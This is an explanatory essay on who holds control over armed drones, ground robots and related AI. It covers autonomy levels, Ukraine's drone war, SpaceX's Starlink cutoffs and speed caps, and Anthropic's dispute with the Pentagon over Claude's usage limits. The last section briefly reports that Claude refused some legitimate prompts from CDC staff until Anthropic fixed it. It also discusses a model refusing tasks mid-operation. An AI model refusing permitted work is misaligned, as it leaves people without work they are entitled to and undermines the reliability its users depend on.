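# Who controls military and police robots, and why that control could be fought over

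## What it means to control an armed robot

A military or police robot is an uncrewed machine (a flying drone, a ground vehicle, a boat or a humanoid) used by armed forces or police. Some carry weapons. A person may steer the robot from a distance, or the robot may perform some or all of its task by itself. Governments control armed soldiers through training, orders and courts martial, but they ultimately depend on the soldiers' willingness to obey. Using a robot removes that dependence. Whoever can make the robot act, change how it acts or stop it has operational control, whether or not the law gives them the right.

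It rarely sits in one pair of hands. Operational control consists of five powers, which different people can hold at the same time:

- giving orders, which means choosing the mission, the area, the hours and the targets;
- holding the keys and communications links, that is, the codes without which the machine rejects a command and the radio, satellite or cable path along which commands travel;
- writing and updating the software that turns a command into movement or fire;
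- supplying parts and data, from batteries to maps and the pictures from which a program learns what a tank looks like;
- stopping the machine, by an abort button, by a switch that the factory built in, or by withholding something the machine needs.

The power to stop a robot overlaps with other kinds of control, since a company can halt a drone by cutting off its satellite link, just as a pilot can by ordering it home. It is still listed separately because a person who can stop a machine often cannot make it do anything else. For example, an exporter who withholds spare parts may ground a whole fleet within months without being able to send any of the aircraft anywhere.

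### One patrol drone, from factory to mission

Suppose that a national border force buys an armed drone to patrol forty kilometres of frontier at night.

At the factory, the maker holds nearly all the power over the aircraft. Its engineers write the flight software, choose the chips and cameras, and decide whether to include a switch for disabling the aircraft remotely. They may also buy parts that contain other people's code. A company called The Fourth Law mass-produces a navigation module for $50 to $100, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which draws on a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. If the aircraft carries such a module, two firms share the power over its software, and the border force may have a contract with only one of them.

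On delivery, the force's technicians load secret keys into the drone so that it accepts commands only from their own ground station. Only the force then holds the keys, provided that the maker kept no copy. The force also controls the link to the drone if the signal travels over its own radio, but if the signal travels through a commercial satellite network, the network's owner controls the link. Relying on a commercial network can be expensive. Severini (2026) writes in *War by Other Means*, an essay on robots and state power, that during the recent Iran war SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over the subscription tier for controlling uncrewed munitions, and each drone ended up costing twice as much.

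Before the first patrol, a commander sets the strip of land the drone will patrol, the hours, the kinds of vehicle that count as suspicious, and whether the pilot must ask permission to fire. A staff officer types these limits into a mission file. If he mistypes a coordinate, the drone will patrol the wrong strip.

The pilot steers the drone in flight and can call it home. The network's owner, the maker (if it built in a switch) or a smuggler with a jammer can also interrupt the flight. If the drone loses its signal, it may land, fly back, circle or carry on with its task, depending on what a programmer chose long before take-off.

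The next morning the maker sends an update and a new set of images for recognising vehicles. The commander gives the same orders, word for word, for the second night, but the drone may now mark as suspicious a van that it would have ignored the night before.

### Legal authority and practical ability

The lawful chain of command over this drone runs from the head of government through the minister and the commander to the pilot. The maker and the satellite company are not part of it, but both can affect what the drone does tonight. The minister has the right to demand a change in the software, but she may have nobody on her staff who can make one.

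Severini argues that this gap widens with time. His example is Project Maven, military planning software that the Pentagon first built with Google and that the data firm Palantir later took over. Once such software becomes part of an army's routine, he writes, the army has difficulty changing or replacing it without its developers, and the knowledge an auditor would need builds up inside the firm.

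A state can seize a firm, but Severini calls that option illusory because a modern defence company's value lies in its ability to innovate quickly, and the staff who make that possible could leave. His argument applies better to developing new weapons than to operating existing ones. To keep an existing fleet flying, a government needs the keys, the servers and a few cooperative engineers, and a court order may well produce all of them. Legal authority gives a government practical control unless the people who run the systems refuse to obey or live in another country. In a coup, they may be willing to obey but unable to tell who the lawful commander is.

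### How autonomy moves power

The pilot matters less as the machine does more of the task by itself. Under remote control, a person steers throughout and decides when to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the US Department of Defense classifies weapons that do more by themselves by the operator's role rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Some guided missiles are in this category. Under supervised autonomy, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

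One machine can fit several of these descriptions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril. The Altius can recognise and track targets and hunt in a coordinated swarm. Anduril has marketed it as a weapon that an operator supervises, but the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve or abort each attack. Those settings and procedures made the drone semi-autonomous, and different ones could make it fit another description.

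As armed robots become more autonomous, decisions about an attack shift from the operator to the people who prepare the system and plan the mission beforehand. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, summarises a report in which Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, described Ukraine's Hornet drones. He said Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away, and AI then directs them onto Russian military targets as they find them. The AI was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. On this account, the launch crew does not choose which truck a Hornet hits. The people who prepared the footage did much to determine what the drone will identify as a Russian truck, and the officer who chose the area determined whose trucks are at risk.

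Limits on a mission can be harder to define than a geographic boundary. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted from the air 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's definitions do not settle whether the swarm may hunt them down one at a time. If the drones are out of contact, what they do will depend on what programmers and planners allowed before launch, whether deliberately or by mistake.

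Commanders keep a good deal of power over autonomous weapons. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means that humans decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. The rules also require a weapon to finish its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or request input from the operator. A commander therefore controls autonomous weapons largely by setting limits in advance, and depends on the software to keep to them.

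Terminal guidance, software that flies a drone the last stretch to its target, takes power away from the owner of the communications link. Many Ukrainian drones now have it. CSIS found that it raises the hit rate of small attack drones from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent, because the drone no longer needs a stable radio signal or a highly skilled pilot. If the signal is jammed or lost in those last seconds, the attack continues, and a pilot who has second thoughts cannot call it off.

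Even with a perfect link, it is unclear how much power a pilot has. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, says in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that keeping a human in the loop is an illusion, since operators are under nearly constant pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. He supports this with a hypothetical case about an operator's incentives, not a count of how often operators overrule the machine, so the size of the effect is unclear. But if operators never use their veto, it gives them little power, and the power they give up passes to the people who design the AI's recommendations.

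### Deployment by late 2026

The largest numbers come from the war in Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says drones carry out more than 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to defence ministry figures in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. The vast majority were supply runs. Units earn points towards new equipment for each successful mission they log, so they have a reason to log everything they can. The growth is still hard to dismiss, because purchases rose too. Between January and late August, the ministry signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots, almost twice the total for 2025 (*Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using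 ground drones*, 2026).

Counts of enemy losses are less reliable. Ukraine claims to have hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 alone, but the General Staff's own tally for the whole period since 2022 stood at 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*).

Most of these totals don't measure autonomy. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade took Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi with none of its own soldiers on the field, but people steered the ground robots by remote control throughout. The Decoder reports that Ukraine's forces bought 10,000 drones with AI features that year. The country produced around two million drones, so about half of one per cent had AI features. Those features covered only single functions, such as navigation or target recognition.

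Sources disagree on whether anyone has used a fully autonomous weapon in this war. CSIS found none on the Ukrainian battlefield. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told *New Scientist* that in a test around mid-2024, ten quadcopters flew at Russian positions near Bakhmut with no connection to an operator. He said crews who later inspected the area with piloted drones found that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Severini treats deaths from autonomous drones as confirmed, but this is too strong, because UNITED24 Media describes Kokhanovskyy's statements as the only evidence of such killings. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) uses the qualifier "if confirmed". Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly find and attack targets without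 an operator. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting altogether.

By September 2026, the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, which buys cheap one-way attack drones, had ordered about 30,000 but received far fewer. Officials planned to buy about 60,000 more and wanted over 200,000 by 2027, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Before the September purchase, officials quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands* said nearly 2,000 drones had shipped after a first batch and thousands more were being prepared.

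In November the Pentagon announced that it had delivered over 25,000 systems to Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Most were defences against drones (more than 24,000), with some 1,300 attack drones and just over 100 sea vessels, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that the Pentagon is also setting up a command for autonomous warfare. Just Security infers from current policy that the US military does not authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon has never directly confirmed this.

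There is evidence that China's army wants armed robots and trains with unmanned equipment, but no reliable count of the armed robots it has. *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026), on the army's website China Military Online, shows troops exercising with robot dogs and drones. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes how Georgetown University researchers went through thousands of the army's procurement requests and found plans for swarms that identify, track and jointly attack targets, though the army may never receive what it requested. Fox News' *Inside China’s AI ‘wolf pack’ drones built with Taiwan conflict in mind* covers an American think tank's report on China's four-legged "robot wolves", which found that they mainly scout and carry supplies, and that humans still make the lethal decisions. Nobody has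 independently verified many of the armed versions that appear in Chinese coverage.

Police forces mostly use robots to watch. By February 2026 over 1,000 American public safety agencies, including fire services, held the federal waivers needed to send drones to emergency calls, according to Electronic Frontier Foundation figures in TechSpot's *First-responder drones are spreading rapidly across the US*. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026) calls the waiver a necessary hurdle before deployment, so agencies that hold one may not yet fly drones. Cincinnati had 25 drones covering roughly 90 per cent of the city by March 2026, Police1's *The hidden return on DFR* reports. New York's police drones fly themselves to selected priority calls and stream video to officers' phones, according to Fernández's *Called 911?* Here too the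 supplier helps decide what the machine does. TechSpot notes that the surveillance company Flock Safety quietly enabled its drones to read licence plates, so they could be used to track cars as well as answer emergencies.

Any dispute over machines like these raises the questions of whose order, key, update or refusal prevails when the holders of the five powers disagree, and what would make that final say worth fighting for. Hardly anyone would start a coup or a war to control a few supply robots, but someone might do so to control the software and keys for most of an army's firepower. That control might be especially tempting because, as Severini observes, a force made up mainly of robots has no deserters or mutineers.

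## Starlink, Elon Musk and Ukraine's drones

SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk controls, runs a satellite internet service called Starlink, which the Ukrainian army uses to fly many of its drones. Since 2022, Musk and SpaceX have made several decisions that affected where those drones could go and how fast. Reporters have reconstructed these events from leaks, denials and corrections, so some parts are much better established than others.

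### How the drones came to need Starlink

Two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink. Musk answered within ten hours that the service was on, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Insurance Journal (2025). Ukraine needed it because a cyberattack that Western officials blame on Russia had just disrupted another satellite operator. SpaceX donated the first terminals. Poland, the United States and Germany sent more, and by April 2025 Ukraine had received over 50,000.

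Ukrainian soldiers first used Starlink terminals to talk to their commanders. Drone crews then used them to send surveillance video to the artillery, and engineers later bolted antennas onto the drones. On a naval drone, an uncrewed boat that usually carries explosives, the antenna lets a distant operator steer the boat and see which ship is ahead. The signal is also hard to jam.

Ukraine's short-range drones mostly fly by radio or fibre-optic cable, but the midrange drones that attack Russian supply lines depend heavily on SpaceX, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*. Even some Hornets, which use AI to find their own targets, carry a Starlink terminal. Starlink does not work over Russia, so the drones that hit Russian refineries use other links.

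SpaceX can remotely disconnect a drone from Starlink in three ways. Its engineers can switch off the hexagonal cells of the coverage map over a chosen area, which they call geofencing. They can also set a speed above which a moving terminal loses its connection. A low limit disconnects drones but leaves stationary command posts online. Finally, SpaceX can block particular users, because every terminal needs an account and SpaceX can see where each terminal is, as an American network builder who volunteers in Ukraine explained in Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026).

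All of these methods interrupt a drone's connection. None of them lets SpaceX steer the drone or choose its target.

### Crimea and Kherson, 2022

In September 2022 Ukraine sent naval drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. A year later Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast, and that the drones had washed ashore harmlessly. Isaacson soon corrected this account, as Snopes (2023) describes. Musk had replied that SpaceX had never activated Starlink there. He said government authorities had sent him an emergency request to switch it on, and he had refused because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). Isaacson first said that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed they had coverage all the way to Crimea,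 and a day later he took responsibility for the mistake in his account.

Both men therefore agree that Ukraine asked for coverage and Musk said no. They don't settle whether he had turned coverage off earlier. The Washington Post, which had printed Isaacson's excerpt, issued a correction, reproduced by The Daily Wire, saying Musk had "already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack began. Musk says SpaceX did not deactivate anything. In both accounts there was no signal for him to cut that night, but in the Post's account his own earlier decision had created the gap.

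The other episode of that month is more serious, though the evidence for its cause is thinner. Three people familiar with the command told Reuters that in late September 2022, as Ukrainian troops advanced in the Kherson region, Musk ordered a senior engineer in California to cut coverage there and in other areas that Russia had seized. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and a Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav "stalled entirely". Ukraine later retook the town.

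Ukrainians at the front confirm that the connection failed. Taras Tymochko, a signals specialist, remembered an outage of several hours, while Maryna Tsirkun, a drone expert, said hers lasted several days. Neither could know why. Only the three unnamed insiders trace the outage to Musk. They believed he feared Russian nuclear retaliation, a fear some senior American officials shared. A SpaceX spokesperson called the reporting "inaccurate" without naming an error, and Musk had written a few months earlier that "we would never do such a thing". Reuters could not establish whether anyone in Washington discussed the shutdown with him. The case is strong because the three sources agree on the order and on the engineer who received it, but no document has confirmed it.

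### Limits on Ukraine in 2023, and on Russia in 2026

*SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones* (Roulette, 2023) reports that in February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine controlling drones through Starlink. She accepted the use of Starlink for military communications but not for offensive purposes. According to SpaceNews, she also pointed to the general commercial agreement that any user signs, and admitted that SpaceX had not thought much about this kind of use.

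She never said what the steps were. That same month Fedorov told a Ukrainian news site that all the terminals in the country worked properly. He had good reason to avoid criticizing a supplier he could not replace, so his statement is weak evidence that nothing had changed. Despite the limits, Ukrainian attack drones continued to carry Starlink antennas, both at sea and in the air.

Russian troops were meanwhile getting terminals through third countries and registering them to front men, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At the end of 2025 they began fitting the terminals to attack drones. Ukraine asked SpaceX for help, and this time the company and the army wanted the same thing. SpaceX first imposed a speed limit on terminals over Ukraine, which was 75 km/h according to Tech Newsday's *Ukraine says Starlink curbs have slowed Russian drone attacks* and 90 km/h according to The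 Insider. An adviser to the defence minister called the limit temporary. In early February 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX introduced a whitelist of approved terminals and cut off all others.

Accounts differ on how the block affected the fighting, though not on whether it happened. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said Russian assaults had fallen in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Russia's defence ministry said that after two weeks its drone units were fighting as effectively as before. According to blue News, the ministry's claim outraged Russian war bloggers, who had been complaining of massive outages. The bloggers support the war and had no reason to flatter Ukraine, so their complaints are stronger evidence than either official claim.

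The speed limit remained in place after the whitelist was introduced. In Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), Kirill Lyukov of the Serhiy Prytula foundation, a Ukrainian charity that supports the army, said Ukrainian drones could fly faster only because the army used special accounts that were exempt from the limit. These accounts belonged to Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments and armed forces. They separated Ukrainian drones from Russian ones, but anyone who could change the terms of this one class of account could also slow the whole Ukrainian fleet.

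### Who slowed the drones in October 2026?

That happened on the night of 14 October, when Ukrainian drones began losing their connection, some at only about 75 km/h. That is close to the limit for ordinary accounts, so the exemption may simply have lapsed at first. The next day the threshold rose to 160 km/h. The 7th Rapid Reaction Corps said that some units had cancelled missions and that links dropped for 10 to 20 seconds in flight, according to Free Press Journal's *Ukraine Says SpaceX Capped Starlink For Its Military, Disrupting Drone Missions*. Other drones drifted until they crashed. The limit affected interceptors most, because at 160 km/h they have little chance of catching the jet-powered drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities.

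SpaceX first told Ukrainian officers that the cause was a technical error. Musk then wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that the military "and ultimately POTUS" decide any limits (Ya Libnan, 2026, *Musk says Trump is ‘ultimately’ responsible for any curbs on Ukraine’s Starshield*). President Trump said, "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon." The secretaries of state and defence denied any involvement, while the vice-president hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk (Arhirova, 2026, *'It wasn’t me, and I don’t think it was Elon'*). Full speed returned on 24 October, and Musk now wrote that SpaceX had "simply enforced our terms" and closed a gap that Ukrainian troops had used for drone strikes (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*). Ukraine disputes that it broke any terms.

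Reporters' sources also disagree. Reuters' sources said the order went from inside the White House to the Pentagon, according to Playtech's *Elon Musk spune că Pentagonul, nu SpaceX, a limitat Starshield în Ucraina*. Mint states as fact that Musk ordered the limits, and that Trump asked him to restore the service after a backlash in Congress. An American government source in Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine* said the decision bypassed the Pentagon and was not based on a presidential order. People close to the matter also doubted that the idea came from politicians, because the politicians' later statements showed that they did not understand the technology.

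These accounts can be partly reconciled. Washington wanted Kyiv to stop bombing Russian refineries. Someone in the White House may have asked for pressure on Kyiv, and SpaceX may have chosen the means, though nobody has published an order. The cap could not have protected the refineries directly, since Starlink doesn't work over Russia, but it could have been a warning. Musk's later statement is the best evidence that SpaceX made the decision, because it contradicts the defence he had offered ten days earlier.

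The speed cap returned in early November. President Zelensky said it covered the whole front line and the occupied territories, and later reported that it no longer applied in Ukrainian-held areas. Bellini's *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine* reports that a SpaceX official denied any change. On 18 November Musk insisted that he had no control over Starshield, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said of SpaceX, "We cannot direct a private company." On 2 December Ukraine's foreign minister said speed limits were still in force, according to UA.News' *Sybiga Announced Speed Limits for Starlink in Ukraine*.

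### What the Pentagon's contracts changed

In 2022 Ukraine's Starlink service depended partly on Musk's generosity. That October he complained that SpaceX could not fund it indefinitely, and a day later he promised to keep paying. In mid-2023 the Pentagon signed an agreement to pay for coverage in Ukraine, which the research firm Quilty Space puts at $537 million. By December 2024 Ukraine also had access to Starshield. Its current contract runs to April 2027 and Germany pays for it, according to sources cited by Militarnyi.

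The contracts put the American government between Musk and the Ukrainian army. On paper, the Pentagon controls Starshield and SpaceX operates it. In The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones*, one commentator says that Starshield is physically separate from Starlink and that the Pentagon, as the customer, made the October decision. Hindustan Times reports instead that the Ukrainian version uses the same satellites and receivers as household Starlink. If that is right, SpaceX's engineers can change the Ukrainian service as easily as any other account, whoever holds the contract.

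The contract gave the Pentagon a way to object. A government source cited by the Hindustan Times said the service partly recovered only after the Pentagon sent SpaceX a notice of non-compliance. The contract probably helped, but only after ten days in which Ukraine lost drones, and it did not prevent a second cap the following month. It also made responsibility harder to assign. Musk had openly defended his refusal over Crimea as his own choice, but once the government was the customer, he and the Pentagon could each say the other was responsible.

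Congress has had little more success. Nine senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, but he replied that the Air Force was better placed to answer, according to EconoTimes' *Pentagon Watchdog Says Air Force Is Better Placed to Address Ukraine Inquiry* (2026). Jim Himes, who takes over the House Intelligence Committee in January, has more leverage. He wrote that his committee cannot approve money for government systems that the government does not fully control, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026). This threatens SpaceX's future work for the United States, which is worth far more to the company than Ukraine's subscriptions.

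### The search for another link

A country that wants to stop depending on Starlink needs another satellite network, and few exist. In mid-2025 SpaceX had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit. Its nearest rival, OneWeb, owned by the French company Eutelsat, had about 650. The European Union was pooling its members' satellites for government use through a project called GOVSATCOM, and Ukraine had expressed interest. A senior Ukrainian official told Reuters that alternatives take time and money, whereas with Starlink "we have a working system".

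HeadTopics' *Selenskyj* reports that since October some drone teams have switched to mobile phone networks, mesh networks (in which each radio passes on its neighbours' signals) or HiSKY, an Israeli satellite provider. All have drawbacks compared with Starshield, and phone coverage reaches only small parts of the battlefield. Poland pays for several providers at once. Its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, argues that a buyer wants the best product at the best price in peacetime, but wants duplicates in wartime.

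Another answer is to build drones that need the link for even less of the flight than drones with terminal guidance do, though this would weaken the pilot's control as well as SpaceX's.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

Musk's defence over Crimea is reasonable in principle. Few people think that a private company must join any attack a customer proposes, and Ukraine was asking SpaceX to provide service where it had none, for an operation meant to sink much of a nuclear power's fleet. AI companies claim a similar right to refuse when they limit what armies may do with their models. SpaceX also faced a risk of its own, because Russia had told the United Nations that month that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" in space could become a legitimate target. Ukraine itself benefited from SpaceX's discretion in 2026, when the company cut off Russian users within days of a request.

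The Kherson and October 2026 decisions are harder to defend. If Reuters' sources are right, Musk withdrew a service without warning in the middle of an operation, from soldiers who had planned around it. An army can change its plan if it is refused service in advance, but a sudden withdrawal may kill people who relied on the link, and the person who made the decision answers to no voter or court for the result. Martha Lane Fox, a member of Britain's House of Lords, objects that Starlink allows Musk's "whims to dictate access to vital infrastructure".

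Musk may have judged the nuclear danger correctly in 2022. Some officials with access to intelligence shared his worry, and nobody can show what Russia would have done. But a president could have overruled those officials and Congress could have questioned them, while Musk faced no such check. He also had a financial interest. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, notes that SpaceX came out of the early war with a heroic reputation and a well-advertised product, while avoiding a large and lasting bill.

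A firm could keep its right to refuse and still spare its customers the worst of this. It could state in the contract which uses it forbids, give notice before it enforces a limit, and say who made each decision. SpaceX did none of these things in October 2026. A company is not really exercising a right of refusal if it says both that it is enforcing its own terms and that the government sets the limits, because someone has to take responsibility for a refusal.

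### Musk's "robot army"

On 22 October 2025 Musk raised the question of control himself, on a call with investors in Tesla, his car company. He was asking shareholders to approve a pay package of up to about a trillion dollars in shares, which could lift his stake to around a quarter of the company. He said he was worried not about the money but that he might build an enormous "robot army" and then lose his job. He was not comfortable building it without at least a "strong influence" over it, though he said he did not want so many votes that shareholders couldn't fire him if he went insane. Shareholders approved the package two weeks later, with more than 75 per cent in favour.

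The robots were Optimus, a humanoid that Tesla was developing for factory work and chores. Musk did not describe them as weapons or mention a military customer, and by "army" he probably meant a very large number. The remark is poor evidence that he planned to command armed machines, but better evidence that he expected whoever ran Tesla to have power over the robots it had built.

A block of votes would give him that power indirectly, mainly by helping him stay chief executive. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. A quarter of the votes is not a majority, but it makes its owner very hard to remove because many small shareholders never vote. Even the largest shareholder cannot log in to a customer's robot or send it an update, but the chief executive can tell an engineer to do so. In the Kherson case, according to Reuters' sources, one instruction to one engineer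 was enough.

The maker of a humanoid would also hold more of the five powers than SpaceX holds over a Ukrainian drone. SpaceX supplies a link and can interrupt it. Tesla would write the software, and if its robots accepted updates from the factory, it could change what they did as well as stop them. A board could dismiss a chief executive who abused this power, but it would need days or weeks, and the Kherson outage may have lasted only hours. A buyer would be safer if it held the keys and its own engineers tested each update before any robot installed it.

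## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons

In the winter of 2025–26, the American company Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over whether Anthropic could forbid the use of its model, Claude, to pick targets without supervision. Claude is a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to answer questions and write software. With the right tools, it can also carry out tasks by itself. Claude has no weapon of its own, but a model that analyses intelligence and acts without supervision might also pick targets.

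SpaceX had power over Ukrainian drones because it could cut their link during a flight. Anthropic could not cut off its model during an operation, but it could train the model before delivery and write limits into the contract. The Pentagon came to see both the training and the contract limits as a threat.

### Two forbidden uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's security agency also cleared the company for Top Secret projects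 after 18 months of vetting.

Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than the one for the public. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

In September 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon now insisted that "all lawful uses" be allowed, according to Anthropic's later court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises. Anthropic gave up its other restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

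Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the Pentagon mainly technical reasons. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he said AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address. He also had a political reason. In an essay that January, he called for a hard line against "AI abuses within democracies", with guardrails on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". He worried that a government could turn such weapons on its own people without needing soldiers willing to fire.

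The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes. The dispute was therefore about who would decide on these uses if the Pentagon changed its mind.

### Limits in a contract and limits in a model

A developer can sue or stop supplying new versions if a customer uses its product in a way their contract forbids, but only if it finds out. Anthropic could not see what Pentagon staff typed into Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing its policy on their version. If an officer had broken the rules, the company would probably have learned of it from a journalist or a whistleblower.

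Engineers reward a model during training for declining certain requests, until it also declines similar requests it has never seen. It then does so wherever the customer installs it, without anyone monitoring its use. The method is blunt because the model has only the text it is given to go on and cannot check who is asking or why. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

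Developers can also run separate software that monitors requests and blocks some of them. Commercial Claude has such a filter, but the equivalent in Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read.

Commanders dislike all this mainly because a model's refusal is harder to deal with than a soldier's, which has little to do with wanting forbidden weapons. An officer can ask a soldier why he refuses, then discipline or replace him. If a model declines a task during an attack, the officer may have no second model ready and no idea which phrase caused the refusal. A Lawfare article that criticized Hegseth's handling of the dispute still accepted that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised concerns about vendor reliability. The Pentagon and its cloud providers reduce the danger by testing each new model before approving it, and the installed copy does not change afterwards,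 but no test can cover every request that a war will produce.

It was also unclear which uses the ban covered. The Altius drone can count as semi-autonomous or as something more, depending on its settings, so someone must decide whether a particular use violates a contract that prohibits "lethal autonomous warfare". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders wanted officials to call them in real time whenever they needed an exception. If his account of the meeting is accurate, no commander under fire should have accepted that arrangement. Amodei has said that the limits concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any part in operational decisions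 beyond its usage policies.

### The breakdown in February 2026

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from early December to early March. The tone was respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Relations worsened when an Anthropic executive made a remark to a Pentagon software vendor that officials took as questioning Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, that January, according to RedState, a news site that supports the administration. Amodei told the Pentagon that his company had no objection to the use, but Michael later cited the remark as a reason for distrust.

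On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that the two threats implied both that Anthropic endangered national security and that national security depended on it.

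Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide such access. At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused the firm of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

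Anthropic received the formal designations on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." After the talks collapsed, the Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Hegseth had used two different laws, and each has its own route to court. Anthropic filed both challenges on 9 March.

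Judge Lin, in San Francisco, heard the case under section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. In her reading, Congress was worried about hidden code and covert sabotage, and arguing openly about contract terms is neither.

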